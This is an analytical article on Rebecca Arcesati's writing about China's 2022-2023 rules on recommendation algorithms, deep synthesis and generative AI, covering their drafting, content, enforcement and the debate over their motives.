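# Rebecca Arcesati on China's algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules

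## Arcesati's starting point in 2021 and the three rules that followed

Rebecca Arcesati is an analyst of Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank that studies contemporary China. In June 2021 she published a long report on how China governs artificial intelligence. Within 26 months, three binding Chinese rules took effect, covering content recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and other synthetic media, and generative AI services such as chatbots. In 2023 she and two co-authors wrote about those rules for a general audience, asking how far censorship explains them and what lawmakers elsewhere might learn from them.

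DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy, lists Arcesati as co-head of the Science, Technology and Innovation Program at MERICS, based in Brussels. She covers China's digital and innovation policy, its AI and data strategies, and its technology relations with Europe and the United States. An old ChinaFile profile lists her as a junior analyst, and a later MERICS profile lists her as lead analyst. Before joining the institute, she helped Italian startups expand in China and worked as a research assistant in the China office of UN Women. She has master's degrees from Peking University and the University of Turin, in China studies and international studies. This training fits the way she reads legal texts, which is mostly for the political aims behind them.

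### Who makes AI rules in China

The three AI rules are departmental rules, not laws in the strict Chinese sense. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only that congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules, which rank below both.

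Departmental rules are therefore quick to write but limited in reach. The Standing Committee normally deliberates on a bill at three meetings, and the public usually gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft. A departmental rule needs a decision at a meeting of the department's leadership and the signature of its head. But a department may only fill in the details of what higher law already provides. Unless a law or an act of the State Council gives it grounds, it may not reduce the rights of citizens and companies, add to their obligations or expand its own powers. Only a law can define crimes and their punishments. The State Council can also change or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate.

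These limits explain two features of the AI rules. Several departments sign them because departments that share responsibility for a subject must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. The opening article also lists the statutes on which the rules are based. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, the recommendation rules cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, among others. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the generative AI rules cite the same three and add a law on scientific progress.

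The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the State Council set up the CAC's predecessor in 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online news and propaganda. In 2014 the State Council reorganised it and put it in charge of online content. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and since 2018 the State Council has listed it as an institution under the party's Central Committee. Laws from 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and privacy to its remit. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

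In 2022 there was reason to question whether the CAC, as a party body, could issue departmental rules. DigiChina pointed out that the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" where Chinese statutes usually refer to departmental rules, and that the CAC, unlike many ministries, publishes no annual rulemaking agenda. In March 2023 the legislature amended the Legislation Law to confirm that other bodies "prescribed by law" may issue rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a party entity with only a nominal state identity. The amendment doesn't name the CAC, but it makes the CAC's authority to issue rules easier to defend. The question probably makes no practical difference to companies, since ordinary ministries co-signed all the AI rules.

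The Cyberspace Administration of China signed the recommendation rules with three other authorities on 31 December 2021. It signed the *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Connection with Internet Information* (2022) with two other authorities, and the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with six.

| Rule | Issuing bodies | In force | Subject |
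|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | CAC; ministries of industry and information technology and of public security; market regulator | 1 March 2022 | Software that selects, ranks or pushes content, goods or tasks to users |
| Deep synthesis provisions | CAC; ministries of industry and information technology and of public security | 10 January 2023 | Algorithms that generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes |
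| Interim Measures on generative AI services | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security; broadcasting regulator | 15 August 2023 | Services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public |

### The 2021 report

Arcesati wrote *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (2021) before the CAC had published even a draft of these rules. MERICS titled the web edition *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, which suits the argument better. China already had many documents on AI ethics. In 2017 the State Council had promised an initial system of laws, regulations and ethical norms for AI by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. In 2019 an expert group under the Ministry of Science and Technology drafted eight principles for "responsible AI", which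 Arcesati considered the most official statement of China's approach so far. A Beijing research academy led work on another set of principles, and an industry alliance launched a joint pledge on self-discipline.

Arcesati argues that companies, scholars and cities take part in China's AI governance, and she rejects the idea that the leadership drives it from the top. Two of the seven members of the science ministry's AI governance committee were executives, one from the e-commerce company JD.com and one from the facial recognition company Megvii. Baidu and Tencent sent proposals on AI ethics directly to the leadership. The committee also included scholars, among them Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, although Arcesati found most academic work on the subject rather abstract and left open how much it could influence policy. The science ministry had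 announced 15 local AI pilot zones by March 2021, and several of them planned their own ethics guidelines or governance committees.

Arcesati's best evidence concerns the public. In 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for making him use facial recognition at the gate, and won. That August the face-swapping app ZAO set off an outcry over privacy and copyright within days of its release. Regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action, and soon afterwards the authorities required online services to label audiovisual content made with deep learning and banned its use for fake news. But Arcesati writes that the debate takes place within limits that the party-state sets, and that regulators make the final rules.

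Arcesati's second main claim is that a wide gap separates ethical principles from anything enforceable. She grants that other countries have the same gap but thinks China's is worse. Few Chinese companies had turned their published ethics codes into procedures. Megvii had at least created an ethics committee, with internal investigations and a channel for whistleblowers, but one of the committee's listed international members said he had never joined.

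Arcesati attributes the gap to incentives. Companies have reason to take ethics seriously because they want to avoid trouble with regulators and customers. But real safeguards take time and money, and the government that calls for ethical AI also supports the industry and is often a major client. A firm that sells facial recognition to the police has political, financial and reputational reasons to build what the police want, and cannot easily refuse. China's leadership also ranks national security and stability above individual rights. Arcesati argues that, given this ranking, protecting most citizens from harmful AI is consistent with using AI to track Uighurs in Xinjiang. She sees the same logic in data protection, where new rules restricted companies but left the state almost free to collect whatever data it wanted for policing.

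Three cases carry the argument:

- In healthcare she found the most developed regulation, with about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. Regulators treated medical AI as medical equipment and concentrated on data security, so bias in the systems went largely unexamined. Existing ethics committees had no authority over the technology firms that built most of the products.
- In autonomous driving, fatal accidents had pushed safety up the agenda. The state planning commission toned down its market-share targets in 2020, and companies, Baidu above all, worked with research institutes on safety and security standards. Commercial and public interests pointed roughly the same way here.
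- In public security the principles had no visible grip. Several companies with a public commitment to ethics, Megvii among them, had links to software for tracking ethnic minorities.

The variation among the cases fits the incentive argument, since safeguards are weakest where the state is the customer. But three sectors are a small sample, and Arcesati chose them herself.

### What the rules bore out

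Arcesati made few clearly testable forecasts. She expected regulation to emerge from the interaction of many parties and political security to keep its priority over ethics in the years ahead. She did not predict the rule on recommendation algorithms that the CAC released in draft on 27 August 2021, nine weeks after her report. DigiChina asked several specialists, including Toner (2021), for their views on the draft in *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*. On 17 September, the CAC and eight other departments issued a plan to govern all internet algorithms within about three years. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has excerpted the plan in translation.

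Arcesati was right about the number of parties, but she focused on the wrong ministry. By January 2022, Sheehan could distinguish three rival approaches inside the bureaucracy (*China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, 2022). The CAC wrote binding rules for online algorithms, a think tank under the industry ministry built tools for testing and certifying AI systems, and the science ministry promoted ethics principles and review boards. Sheehan gave the CAC "the clear upper hand" and called the science ministry's approach the lightest. Arcesati had put the science ministry's principles near the centre of her account. Her timeline of major developments since 2017 contains no document from the CAC, and she credits the labelling rule that followed the ZAO affair only to "authorities". However, the CAC had not yet made its plans clear when she wrote.

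Sheehan's later work for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) supports the many-actors claim better than a list of committee members does, since members may have had little influence on the rules. He broke the three regulations down into their terms, concepts and requirements, traced these to their origins, and found that Chinese academics, bureaucrats and journalists had all shaped them.

The gap between principle and rule narrowed quickly. Companies could ignore the 2019 principles without legal consequences, but the law now requires providers of recommendation services to review their algorithms, set up technology ethics review and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Even so, the problem of bias that Arcesati had noticed in medical AI arose again. Toner and colleagues record that the draft would have barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but regulators dropped those words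 from the final text. The State Council also appears to have comfortably met its target of an initial legal system by 2025, if departmental rules count towards it.

Her claim about political priorities has held up best. In the same paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Sheehan describes information control as a central goal of all three measures, while noting that they contain much else. The rules also leave the state's own uses of AI mostly alone. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies both the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) and the deep synthesis provisions as applying primarily to the private sector rather than the government. The recommendation rules cover algorithms that provide internet information services to users, and a police camera network that searches for Uighur faces is not such a service. The practice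 that troubled Arcesati most in 2021 therefore fell outside these regulations.

The three rules deal with online services and hardly cover healthcare or autonomous driving, so those two cases remain untested. The ZAO episode, a side story in the report, was a better guide to what followed. A consumer product caused alarm, the regulator responded with a narrow rule, and later rules built on it.

### Her later texts on the rules

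Arcesati returned to the subject in April 2023 with Wendy Chang, a MERICS colleague, in The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI*. They discuss the draft generative AI rules and, more briefly, the deep synthesis provisions. This time they credit the CAC with the response to ZAO. The second article, written with Vincent Brussee, came out in The Diplomat on 7 August 2023, and MERICS republished it as *China's censors back down on generative AI*. It covers the final Interim Measures, which the CAC had relaxed considerably since the draft. The arguments in each article are those of both co-authors.

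These are short commentaries. MERICS puts the reading time of the August piece at four minutes, against 39 for the 2021 report, and neither article goes through a rule clause by clause. The recommendation rules get the least attention. Arcesati and Chang do not discuss them by name, and Arcesati and Brussee cover them in a passage on the party's wish to turn algorithms towards officially endorsed values. Arcesati's more recent work covers other parts of Chinese AI policy. It includes an April 2026 report on robotics with Chang and Altynay Junusova (in MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* listing) and a July 2026 comment on a speech about AI by Xi Jinping.

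## The recommendation and deep synthesis rules, 2022 to early 2023

The recommendation provisions, the oldest of the three rules, cover more than recommendations. In Toner and colleagues' translation, the definition includes algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or dispatch and make decisions. The rule applies to both video feeds and the software that sends couriers to restaurants.

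### Content duties and user rights

Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content in line with official values. The duty is most concrete for the places every user sees, such as front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows, where providers must actively present suitable content and set up ways for staff to intervene manually. Another clause forbids them to manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion, so in effect they must steer the trending list, but only in the direction the state prefers.

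Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, traces these duties to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The party's flagship newspaper, the *People's Daily*, responded that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an era of algorithms. A year later the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and within two days the app had replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In Sheehan's account, the party intervened because it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm.

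The provisions also give users some control. A provider must offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can choose or delete the tags that describe them, and a provider must give them an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. Toner, commenting on the 2021 draft, doubted that the finer controls would achieve much. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, bases its recommendations largely on which videos people watch and for how long, and a list of tags captures little of that. She expected users' only real option to be turning personalisation off entirely, which few would want in an app built around it.

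Other clauses protect particular groups:

- **Consumers:** providers may not use people's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices or terms.
- **Minors:** providers may not lead them into online addiction or push content that encourages unsafe behaviour.
- **The elderly:** services must suit their needs, and providers must watch for fraud against them.
- **Workers:** platforms that dispatch work must protect pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and hours.

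A company that breaks the rules on the off switch, user tags or filing can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. This fine does not apply to the duties on positive energy, minors, the elderly, workers or prices, for which the authorities have to rely on whatever penalties other laws and rules provide. The draft had capped fines at 30,000 yuan, about $4,600, which Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, writing alongside Toner, called minimal for companies with billions in turnover.

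### The delivery workers' clause

The clause on dispatched work has the best-documented history of any in the provisions. Sheehan and Du (2022) trace it in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost 98 percent of food delivery in China, which had six million delivery drivers. Their algorithms assigned orders and set delivery times. In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publisher, reported that drivers sped and ran red lights to avoid heavy fines for lateness. Some of the recommended routes sent them against traffic or through walls. The article drew on years of research by Chinese labour sociologists.

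The article spread widely, and state media joined the criticism. Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people took as an attempt to pass the problem to customers. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" and adopt a moderate one with looser time limits. The CAC's draft followed a month later and included the clause on workers. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason.

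The clause is vague, but it had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan did not study whether drivers' lives improved, but he mentions anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling and precarious. Meanwhile, the police detained drivers who organised strikes.

### Meituan's filing in the algorithm registry

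Meituan also had to file its delivery algorithm with the CAC. The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning that they can sway or organise the public. Food delivery does not obviously meet this test, yet both Meituan and Ele.me filed, and the first batch of filings included apps that recommend parenting tips. Either the regulator interprets the test broadly or companies file to be safe.

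A provider must file within ten working days of starting its service. It submits its name, the service's form and field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. If the file is complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept it within 30 working days and issue a number, which the provider displays in its app with a link to the public entry. The provider must report changes within ten working days and, if it closes the service, cancel the filing within 20 working days. It must also carry out a separate security assessment.

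Meituan's public entry is more informative than most. It states that the company's algorithm produces four estimates of the delivery time and shows the longest. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, looked at the first 30 filings, which the CAC released in August 2022, and found little meaningful detail. The entry for trending searches on Weibo, a social network, describes a calculation that an outsider could have guessed. The algorithm adds up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

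Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the registry's user manual that the regulator receives more information than the public does. Companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset they used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. They also upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual does not show what the self-assessment must contain, so it could be thorough or a formality.

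Sheehan and Du concluded that filing apparently did not give the state direct access to the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it did. The CAC might not have known how to use the code anyway. In one meeting, ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms to officials in metaphors and simplified language. In 2023 regulators began to use the registry more like a licensing system for generative AI, accepting a filing only once the model satisfied them, even though the 2022 text provides only for a check that the filing is complete.

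One possible model for the registry was New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which an expert cited during the CAC's consultations. Sheehan notes that New York's directory lets citizens see what their government uses, while the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives the state more information than it gives the public.

### ZAO and the first labels

The second rule began with worries about deepfakes. In The Diplomat, Arcesati and Chang trace its labelling requirement to ZAO, the face-swapping app in Arcesati's 2021 report. ZAO could use a single portrait to put a user's face on an actor in a famous film scene within seconds. It came out on a Friday in August 2019, and by Sunday, according to MIT Technology Review, it was the most downloaded free entertainment app in Apple's Chinese store. Its terms let the company use people's photos worldwide, permanently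 and without payment.

Arcesati and Chang write that regulators soon ordered ZAO "off the shelves", but the evidence for such an order is thin. China Daily's *Experts* (2019) reported that the industry ministry had summoned Momo, the app's owner, and told it to collect data lawfully, revise its user agreements and guard against fraud. The article doesn't mention a removal. Masters of Media's *The Worrisome Biometrics* (2019), a university blog post from the same month, reports that the app was no longer in Apple's store and that WeChat had blocked its videos. So ZAO probably did disappear for a time, but it isn't clear that a regulator removed it.

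The CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the labelling rule that followed in November 2019. It also required providers to set up ways to dispel rumours. Arcesati and Chang describe it as a duty to label "any AI-generated content", which is too broad, since the rule covered only audio and video.

ZAO more likely sped up the labeling duty than inspired it. Sheehan also thinks the 2019 rule was probably a hasty response to the outcry over the app, but officials were already working on deepfakes. In February 2019 a video that swapped one actress's face for another's had gone viral, and by April a legislative committee had proposed a ban on using technical fabrication to violate people's rights to their likeness. That spring the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also had an industry alliance set up a committee that took deepfakes as one of its first subjects.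 The CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a set of questions and answers on the rule, cites deepfakes and risks to political security but does not name ZAO.

### What the deep synthesis provisions require

The 2022 provisions, in the translation that AGORA hosts, expanded on this outline. Providers must attach a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit, without interfering with use. They must also add a conspicuous label where the result might confuse or mislead the public. The label requirement covers chatbots and writing tools that simulate people, synthetic voices, face swaps and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove or hide the mark or the label.

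If a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt its user to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The provider does not have to get the consent itself, as A&O Shearman's *China brings into force Regulations on the Administration of Deep Synthesis* also explains. A face-swapping app could therefore satisfy this clause with a reminder that many users will ignore.

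Providers must also verify users' real identities and review what users enter and what the system produces. When they find that someone has used the service to spread false information, they must act to dispel the rumour, keep records and report it. App stores must check that a deep synthesis service has completed its filing and security assessments.

The filing duty follows the one in the recommendation rule but also covers "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind a service. Companies must carry out a security assessment, or hire a professional body to do it, for tools that edit faces or voices or that generate content that might involve national security or the nation's image. New products and functions with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity need an assessment under separate state rules.

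Arcesati and Chang summarise most of this correctly, but two of their phrases go beyond the text. They write that providers must ensure that training data "has been lawfully obtained", but the clause requires providers to keep training data secure and to follow privacy law where the data include personal information. It does not address, for example, whether a company may train on copyrighted pictures. They also write that providers must "submit their algorithms for review", but according to the registry's manual, providers submit descriptions, lists of datasets and a self-assessment.

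They call deep synthesis "a term used earlier for generative AI", which is roughly right historically. Tencent's research institute promoted the term in May 2020 because it thought "deepfake" was unscientific and stigmatized useful technology, and Sheehan also equates deep synthesis with what people now call generative AI. The legal definition includes question-and-answer dialogue, so it already covered chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT, five days after the CAC and its partners signed the rule.

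Deep synthesis and generative AI overlap only partly in law. Deep synthesis includes editing as well as generating content, such as changing a voice, restoring an old photograph or reconstructing an object in 3D. The Interim Measures of 2023 regulate services that generate content for the public. A chatbot falls under both rules, while a photo restoration tool fits more naturally under the older one. The newer rule did not replace the older one. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, lists the deep synthesis and recommendation provisions among China's main AI rules.

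### Censorship and other motives

Arcesati's two articles explain the motives behind these rules slightly differently. In April 2023, she and Chang wrote that China's approach to generative AI was largely prompted by a desire to keep internet censorship working, though they thought foreign lawmakers could still learn from it. In August, in the article that MERICS republished, she and Brussee argued that the party-state wants to "both tame and harness" algorithms that can shape public opinion, so that they promote official values rather than enrich powerful corporations. But they wrote that censorship was not the only driver, citing the state's campaign against technology companies, its concern about addiction, financial risk and scams, and clauses on minors and the elderly.

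The phrase "tame and harness" fits the recommendation provisions. They tame algorithms by banning addictive design and rigged rankings, and harness them by requiring platforms to fill trending lists with approved content. Both had already happened in the Toutiao affair, when the authorities punished the app and it added a channel for the party's news.

The second claim also holds. Seven of the provisions' 35 articles make up a chapter on users' rights, and the clause on delivery workers can't plausibly be meant as censorship. As more departments joined after the draft, the agencies added the clause on the elderly and another against monopolies, which moved the provisions further from pure content control. Creemers made much the same point in 2021, when he wrote that political content was not the only issue and that the rules reflected the party's paternalism about online morality.

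That paternalism makes the motives hard to separate. The article on minors bans content that leads to addiction and, in the same sentence, content that violates "social morals". A regulator can use the article to protect children or to remove content the party finds distasteful.

Some motives also mattered more than others. Sheehan finds that concern about online content started both rules and that protections for users and workers were added later. The delivery case fits this order. *Renwu*'s criticism succeeded after the leadership had already turned against the big platforms, and the state took up the drivers' complaint while it locked up their organisers. Arcesati and Brussee are right that censorship is not the only motive, but their short article barely shows how much the other aims depended on the party's approval.

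### Enforcement and new labels up to 2026

The CAC ran a campaign on recommendation algorithms in 2024. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reports that the following May the agency said it had achieved some results, but that problems persisted with how the functions worked and with the quality of recommended content. That is a modest record for a rule more than three years old. The agency promised closer oversight.

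The registry kept growing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released its fifth batch of deep synthesis filings in April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024). The much larger figures now in circulation come from a separate procedure under the Interim Measures and do not measure the size of the algorithm registry. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 generative AI services filed by the end of October 2026, and another 955 applications registered because they build on a model that someone else has filed.

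Labelling is the part of these rules that has changed most. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on the recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI rules. It keeps the two kinds of label from the deep synthesis rule but defines them more precisely. Explicit labels are words, sounds or graphics that users can clearly perceive, while implicit labels are placed in a file's data, where users will not easily notice them. Services on the 2022 list of potentially misleading uses must add explicit labels.

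Enforcement followed in 2026. In February, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, noted a crackdown on false content spread without AI labels. In April, GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reported action against the video editor Jianying, the Cat Box app and the Instant Dream AI website for failing to label synthetic content properly. The measures included summonses, correction orders and warnings. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the 2025 labelling rules. By July, Merits & Tree reported, the first stage of a wider campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

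## The generative AI rules, from the April 2023 draft to the August 2023 text

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took comments until 10 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on administrative measures for generative artificial intelligence services*. A CAC meeting approved the measures on 23 May, according to the official Chinese text, but the agency and its six co-signers did not issue them until 10 July, with "Interim" added to the title. Between Arcesati's April article with Chang and her August article with Brussee, the rules became much less demanding for developers, and her account more optimistic.

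### What changed between the texts

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and China Law Translate translated the final text. The table compares the main clauses of the two versions.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China; organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt |
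| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality and increase those same four properties |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment | Providers must submit one to the CAC before offering any service to the public | Only services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity need one |
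| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values"; no subversion, separatism or content that may upset economic or social order | Providers and users must uphold the same values; the list of banned content drops economic order and adds harm to the nation's image |
| Bad outputs | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months so that they do not recur | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
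| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | No fine of its own; warnings, correction orders and suspension, plus any penalties in other laws |

The scope may have changed less than the English translation suggests, because the draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public. The final text removed this ambiguity. Han Kun wrote in July 2023 that the exemption greatly lightened the burden on model development and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use AI internally.

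Dropping the fine matters little, because the maximum was small and the authorities can still suspend a service, which would hurt a large company far more. Other laws also carry heavier penalties, such as the Personal Information Protection Law's fine of up to one million yuan for a company that refuses to correct a violation.

The final text also dropped the draft's ban on profiling users based on what they typed, and it narrowed the duty to prevent addiction from all users to minors. The CAC removed a clause on checking users' real identities too, although the deep synthesis rule still requires those checks and also covers chatbots. Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, a note in a Harvard law journal, call the removal a clear win for technology companies and privacy advocates, but the remaining requirement makes it a smaller one.

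### A public chatbot and a hospital's own model

Under the draft, a company launching a public chatbot would have had to submit a security assessment, file its algorithm, check its users' identities and vouch for the truth of its training data. If the chatbot gave a banned answer, the company would have had three months to retrain the model. Under the final text, it almost certainly still needs the assessment and the filing, since a chatbot that discusses any topic with the public can plausibly sway public opinion. But the final text relaxes the standard of truth. The company must take effective steps to improve its data and answers, but on the wording of the rule, an honest error in one answer is no longer a violation in itself.

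Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own records to suggest diagnoses to its own doctors. On the broad reading of the draft, the hospital would have been using a generative AI product and would have had to follow at least the general rules on content and discrimination, but it would not have needed a security assessment, because that clause covered only services to the public. The final text exempts the hospital, though the law on personal information still protects its patients. If the hospital later puts the model in an app for patients, it loses the exemption, and it needs an assessment if the regulator thinks a diagnostic tool can sway the public.

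The exemption clearly covers a hospital that uses a model, but much less clearly covers a company that sells the same model to many hospitals. Arcesati and Brussee give medical diagnosis as an example of an exempt application. But Abiri and Huang point out that Chinese law does not define "the public", and that criminal and administrative law use the term for any open-ended group, including companies. On their reading, a vendor that accepts any hospital as a customer serves the public.

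### From the April worry to the August retreat

In their April article in The Diplomat, Arcesati and Chang argue that China had overtaken the United States in writing rules for a technology in which the United States led. ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, had just made an "underwhelming debut". They attribute China's speed partly to its political system, in which nobody can challenge broad restrictions. They see censorship as the main motive but also describe more ordinary harms. In 2021, for example, Chinese authorities found that criminals had made face videos from photos scraped from the internet and used them to open online payment accounts.

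The official questions and answers on the final rules also suggest mixed motives. They mention false information, violations of personal data rights, weak data security and bias. They also cite Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. Although an official explanation shows which aims the government wanted to claim and not which mattered most, it would be hard to read the rules as censorship alone.

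Arcesati and Chang thought the feasibility of enforcing the draft was "up in the air", and they feared that the party's obsession with information control would hold back Chinese AI. In their view, Beijing might have to accept that chatbots would sometimes give politically sensitive answers. They expected democracies to regulate more slowly but thought they might offer the technology better conditions. Their summary of the draft is mostly accurate, including on the duty to guarantee the accuracy of training data. However, they say "all new products" would need a security assessment, whereas the clause covered only those offered to the public.

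By August the CAC had, in Arcesati and Brussee's words, "had a tough awakening". They argue in their MERICS article that the agency had seldom regulated AI in a field of such intense geopolitical competition. American export controls of October 2022 had made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the advanced chips they use to train models. Chinese AI experts also objected that nobody could vouch for the truth of the vast amounts of text used to train a large language model. So the CAC softened the rules, and Arcesati and Brussee concluded that they did not appear to threaten innovation or private technology firms.

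They also thought the state cared most about uses other than chatbots. Central and local governments were supporting models for drug discovery, manufacturing and court paperwork, and Huawei had just launched a set of models whose uses included finding faults in rail freight carriages. On this view, the exemption for non-public uses was industrial policy that let the CAC stay strict with chatbots while factories and laboratories went ahead with generative AI.

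There is good evidence that experts objected to the draft. Abiri and Huang describe a seminar at which Xu Ke, a law professor, said that developers could hardly ensure the legality of all their pre-training data. Wang Liming, who helped draft China's civil code, argued that strict liability for providers would hinder the technology. The final text was closer to what they wanted.

The link to rivalry with the United States is plausible, but more of an inference. China's economy was also slumping in 2023, and in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Zhang gives that as another reason to reassure investors. She thinks the final text was a compromise that the CAC reached with other departments after intense negotiations. The seven-week gap between the CAC's approval and the joint release is consistent with that, but it doesn't show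 who asked for which change.

Two of Arcesati and Brussee's paraphrases need correcting. They quote the new standard for training data as "sufficient measures", but the official term is "effective measures". The difference could matter in a dispute, since a company might take measures that seem sufficient and still fail to improve its data. They also write that the rules exempt "all research and development activities", but the exemption applies only to those who don't serve the public. A company with a public chatbot must follow the rules on pre-training data and human data labelling, which are both part of development.

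The headline, "China's censors back down", also overstates the concessions. The CAC gave way on accuracy, in-house use and deadlines, but it kept the political content rules, made providers answerable for what their models produce, and added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. Arcesati and Brussee acknowledge this later, writing that companies must still solve the "political alignment problem", which means finding technical ways to keep banned content to a minimum.

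Arcesati (2024), in *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, writes that the CAC "partly relaxed" the planned burden to win the support of industry, "likely" to help domestic innovators. This is more careful than the August 2023 article, which described the regulator yielding to pressure from companies and experts. The 2024 brief instead emphasizes the state's recruitment of companies for a national effort, in which it can offer them lighter regulation alongside subsidies for computing power and state laboratories that pool talent and equipment. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that needs an industry's help has good reason to listen to its complaints.

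Arcesati's view of the CAC's aims hardly changed between April and August 2023. Both articles from that year treat control of information as a lasting priority. But she revised her estimate of how much control the CAC would give up for growth, because the rules had changed.

### A brake on AI or a boost for it

Abiri and Huang read the final text in almost the opposite way. They argue that China chose to slow generative AI for domestic political reasons, and that the rest of the world could use the pause to think. Their main evidence is how the rules assign liability. The Interim Measures specify what a model must not produce but not which precautions are enough, and they don't exempt a provider that took reasonable care. In Chinese law, they write, "effective" measures often means measures that worked. A company therefore cannot know in advance whether it has done enough, so it will be very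 cautious.

This is a good argument about incentives, but it is weaker on intentions, because rules can slow an industry without anyone having wanted that. The final text also contains clauses that make little sense if the aim was to slow the industry, such as support for shared computing resources and public training data. Abiri and Huang themselves list many of the concessions the CAC made after the draft.

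Zhang argues that the Interim Measures mainly help the industry. Much of the text repeats existing law, and it gives little detail on difficult questions. For instance, the measures bar providers from infringing intellectual property when they train a model, but do not define infringement. A regulatory crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies, and in Zhang's view the real function of the rules was to signal to investors that AI would not be next. Zhang warns that such leniency protects the public poorly and could allow dangers to build up until it is too late to reverse them.

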